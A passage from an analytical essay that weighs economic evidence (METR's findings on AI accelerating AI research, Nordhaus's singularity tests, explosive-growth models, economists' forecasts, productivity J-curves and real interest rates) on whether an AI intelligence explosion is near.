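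A doubling of overall progress would imply that researchers have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to double or triple the pace. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she roughly estimates that labour is now ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

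Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments (separate from the compute it uses for training). If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, as Tadepalli's model assumes, doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. After accounting for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. If this is right, the feedback depends heavily on money, which supports Hanson's argument that a project cannot easily do without customers.

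METR's findings do support Yudkowsky on two points. First, the acceleration happened while AI sales were a tiny part of world output, so a small share does not rule out that AI is already speeding up AI research. Second, the acceleration was hard to see from outside because, as Yudkowsky predicted, the prototypes were ahead of the products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models make this argument untenable.

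But a doubled pace is not enough for an explosion, which would need each speed-up to produce another at least as large. In the earlier example, a doubled pace shows that *k* is above zero, not that it is above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

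Anthropic also differs from the isolated project in Yudkowsky's story. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its sales were growing about tenfold a year up to this spring, and they help pay for its computing power. As Christiano expected, profitable systems have come first at this company, though they are barely visible in GDP. AI developers' revenue would have given earlier warning than world growth, which has not yet sped up.

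### How much should a small share change the odds?

Suppose you start with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years, and you think that if none is coming, there is a 95% chance that AI's share of the economy would be small today. You then learn that it is small. How far your estimate should fall depends on how likely a small share would be if an explosion *were* coming, and the two sides disagree about that.

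This example starts with a 20% chance of an explosion and assumes a 95% chance that AI's share of the economy would be small if no explosion were coming. If you agree with Yudkowsky that explosions mostly arrive without an economic build-up, you might put the chance of a small share before an explosion at 80%. The chance of an explosion is then (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 17%. If you expect a long build-up and put the chance of a small share before an explosion at 20%, the result is 5%. At 50%, it is about 12%. At 95%, the estimate stays at 20%, because a small share would be equally likely either way.

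Hanson and Yudkowsky can agree on every figure for AI revenue and still disagree about what the figures show. They need to argue about how likely it is that AI's share of the economy would still be small before an intelligence explosion. That depends on whether self-improvement has a threshold, how much an AI project needs customers, and whether deployment can keep up with research.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how soon the explosion is supposed to come. On Christiano's view, a small share today would be very surprising if the first one-year doubling of world output began next year, because most of the four-year doubling that comes before it should already have happened. If the one-year doubling began in five years, the four-year doubling would not have to start until next year, so a small share now would be much less surprising. Even for someone who accepts Christiano's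 view, AI's small share is therefore strong evidence against an explosion in the next year or two but much weaker evidence against one around 2031.

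## Do growth statistics and interest rates show that rapid change is far off?

Growth statistics show that AI has not transformed the economy yet, but they would probably look much the same if a fast takeoff were only a few years away. Long-term interest rates should be better evidence, because they depend on what investors expect over the coming decades. They don't clearly point to rapid change either, although economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower them.

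### Nordhaus's model and tests

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose tests Hanson has endorsed, asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) whether better computers could make economic growth keep rising, which he calls a singularity. He argues that cheap computing is not enough, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether growth keeps rising depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace those other inputs.

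Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25 and information capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour, so its share of their costs rises. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital's share falls as it gets cheaper, and the slow growth of labour eventually limits output however good the computers are.

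With an elasticity above 1, growth accelerates because the economy can produce more information capital but not more workers. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at

α × (technical progress + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is capital's share of income. As α approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on capital. Each year's output pays for more capital, and each dollar of capital produces more than it did the year before, so growth itself speeds up. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth shoots up after about 70 years, even though the pace of technical progress never changes. Wages rise very quickly too, though labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing.

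Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data. One sign is faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured increases in labour and capital do not explain. He dates the singularity to the year when economic growth passes 20%. In his simulation, this happens at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

| Expected sign | Result in the 2017 version |
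|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio had slowly fallen |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
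| Unmeasured gains from computing showing up in other industries | No |

The first version, from 2015, used a different list of tests. According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus tested for falling capital prices and faster wage growth, but had no separate tests for the elasticity or for mismeasurement. The results were similar. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that four of the six predictions had failed and that the other two implied a wait of a century or more. Nordhaus's 2021 version kept the 2017 list of tests. He still found that the singularity was not near, but called this conclusion tentative.

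The century-long waits come from extending trends in a straight line, a method Nordhaus calls primitive, and his own model does not follow a straight line. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% means multiplying that ratio by six, which takes about 7,800 times as much effective capital (six to the fifth power). That would take 64 years if effective capital grew 15% a year, or 13 years if it doubled every year. The capital stock as a whole is not improving nearly that fast, but the quality-adjusted output of AI has been growing much faster than the stock has been improving, so the date depends on how soon AI becomes a large part of all capital.

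More recent data give a similar picture. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's, and found no decisive evidence of a transformation as of 1 July. Productivity growth shows no break from recent levels. The lab rates two indicators as strong evidence, one of them capital's share of income. But it compares each indicator with a range centred on its 2010 trend level, so a share that was already rising can be rated "strong" just because it kept rising. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's capital-output test, because the ratio could fall in a highly automated economy, where each unit of capital might produce more. His negative result on that test may therefore not count against a singularity.

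### Models in which growth explodes

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looks much further back. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output grew. AI that substitutes well for workers could restore it, since extra output would pay for more AI. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

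Explosive growth may not need faster innovation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, each machine could do a worker's job, and an economy that saved about 20% of its output could grow more than 30% a year with no further technical progress. They give widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 about even odds, because regulation, slow automation, or inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy, could hold growth back.

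Ordinary growth today does not contradict these models, because they describe what happens once AI can replace most labour. Hanson published one himself in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, output grows at a familiar 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is widely used, and at about 40% a year afterwards. In that model, there is little sign of the change in the growth rate beforehand.

### Why many economists expect modest gains

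The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He takes about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggest that AI saves about 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

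This method works well for small changes, but the inputs describe AI much as it was in the early 2020s. If AI could profitably do 40% of tasks at a 30% saving, the same formula would give 12%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially its use in research, where heavier use of computing might double productivity growth. His figure is a reasonable estimate of what current AI would do if it improved little, but because it assumes little improvement, it can't be evidence for it.

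Other forecasters expect faster growth, but not explosive growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official projections.

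The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, though a typical 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Their reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

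If these economists are right, GDP is a poor way to detect a takeoff. American growth often changes by more than a percentage point between years, so it would be hard to tell 3.5% from 2.5% for several years. Today's ordinary growth would then be almost as likely just before an intelligence explosion as without one. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress, so a forecast of 2.5% growth doesn't imply that the forecaster expects slow AI progress.

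Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has given the best explanation of how very capable AI could leave growth modest. In work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he argues that the tasks AI cannot do limit how much the other tasks can raise output. Suppose a job has many necessary tasks, and AI does half of them instantly and for free. The worker can then spend all day on the other half, so output doubles but rises no further, however good the AI is at its half. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks, output per worker rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 10 when *s* is 90%. If the remaining 10% always needs a person, growth from this source stops at that tenfold increase.

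Consumer spending provides some evidence for this. Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. People did not buy enough extra of the cheaper goods for those goods to dominate the economy. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share rose while its prices fell.

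But the bottleneck argument also implies that most of the growth comes late. Suppose AI takes over another five percentage points of tasks each year. Reaching 50% takes ten years and doubles output per worker, or about 7% growth a year. Going from 90% to 95% takes only one year and also doubles output per worker. Jones's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth will explode while important tasks remain unautomated, but it gives little reason to expect a long warning if AI eventually automates nearly everything.

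*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made on this disagreement in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet is about explosive growth, not AI's abilities. If Kokotajlo is right that AI could become dangerous before GDP responds, Moll and Ho could still be on course to win when a catastrophe is close.

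### The productivity J-curve

Hanson expects AI to pay off slowly because firms have to reorganise around it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have shown how this reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first, because it is an investment that the national accounts mostly leave out.

A firm with 100 workers might move five of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls, although the five are producing something valuable. Some years later, the new system raises sales by 10%. Measured productivity jumps, but the statistics overstate the gain because they exclude the earlier work as an investment. Plotted over time, the dip and later rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used stock-market values to estimate the hidden investment related to computer hardware and software.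 After adjusting for it, they found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing figure, because productivity would be flat early in a J-curve and also if AI were not very useful. National figures can't yet distinguish the two cases, but data on individual firms could. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted AI early should spend heavily on reorganising, fall behind similar firms for a while, and then overtake them. Investors might notice first, in which case these firms' share prices would rise relative to their measured assets before their output rose. If AI has little effect, early adopters will still be level with other firms after several years, and many will cut their AI budgets.

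Some of the delay may come from investment that the statistics do count. Data centres count as capital as soon as they are built, so a construction boom raises measured inputs before the extra output arrives, which temporarily lowers measured productivity. But even a clear J-curve, with productivity falling and then rising, would show only that AI is useful. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised total factor productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points without leading to an intelligence explosion.

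### What interest rates imply

GDP describes the past, while the interest rate on a thirty-year bond depends partly on what people expect over the next thirty years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest after inflation) would already be high. The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula:

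*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If people came to expect 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. The rate rises because people who expect to be far richer in ten years would rather borrow than save today, so lenders can charge more.

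An expected catastrophe has the same effect, because savings are no use after extinction. If people thought there was a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about five percentage points higher. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either outcome, but on this theory low rates are evidence against both.

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data points are not fully independent, but the results were similar when they used inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In an earlier post, they had noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

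The evidence from real interest rates has since shifted slightly towards rapid change. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year real yield as mild evidence of transformation, up from neutral in an earlier edition. The lab describes rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, which is far below 11%.

Investors are therefore unlikely to be *confident* of explosive growth soon, but they could still think it has a real chance. Suppose they see a 20% chance (the break-even point in Moll's bet) that growth will jump to 10% for the last three years of a ten-year bond's term. With the same values of ρ and θ, the bond's yield rises by only about 0.4 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a rise that small.

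It is also unclear whether news of AI progress pushes interest rates up. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. In the abstract of an earlier version, which covered fewer releases, they interpreted the falls as signs of lower growth expectations or a smaller perceived chance of extreme outcomes (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2025). In the 2026 version, they suggest instead that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

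That second reading is possible because the formula leaves out uncertainty. People who think AI might make them rich but might also take their jobs could decide to save more, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates also depends on the kind of growth. If AI is going to bring goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, it may make sense to save for them. These effects would have to be large to cancel out an expected jump to 10% growth, but they could easily outweigh a small change in the probability of such a jump. The bond market is therefore better evidence that investors don't expect a boom than that they don't see a modest chance of one.

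Investors may also be wrong, and those who know better may have trouble profiting from the mistake. Someone who expects real rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years. Any profit would be useless if AI kills everyone, and it would matter less to someone AI is about to make rich anyway.

A good reply is that the investor doesn't have to wait for the takeoff. If real rates went from 3% to 11%, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would lose about 90% of its value, and the loss would come as soon as other investors changed their minds. In a slow takeoff, an investor who saw it coming would have years to collect the profit, and so a strong reason to act now. In a takeoff that takes a few weeks, other investors might not change their minds until it was too late for anyone to spend the money.
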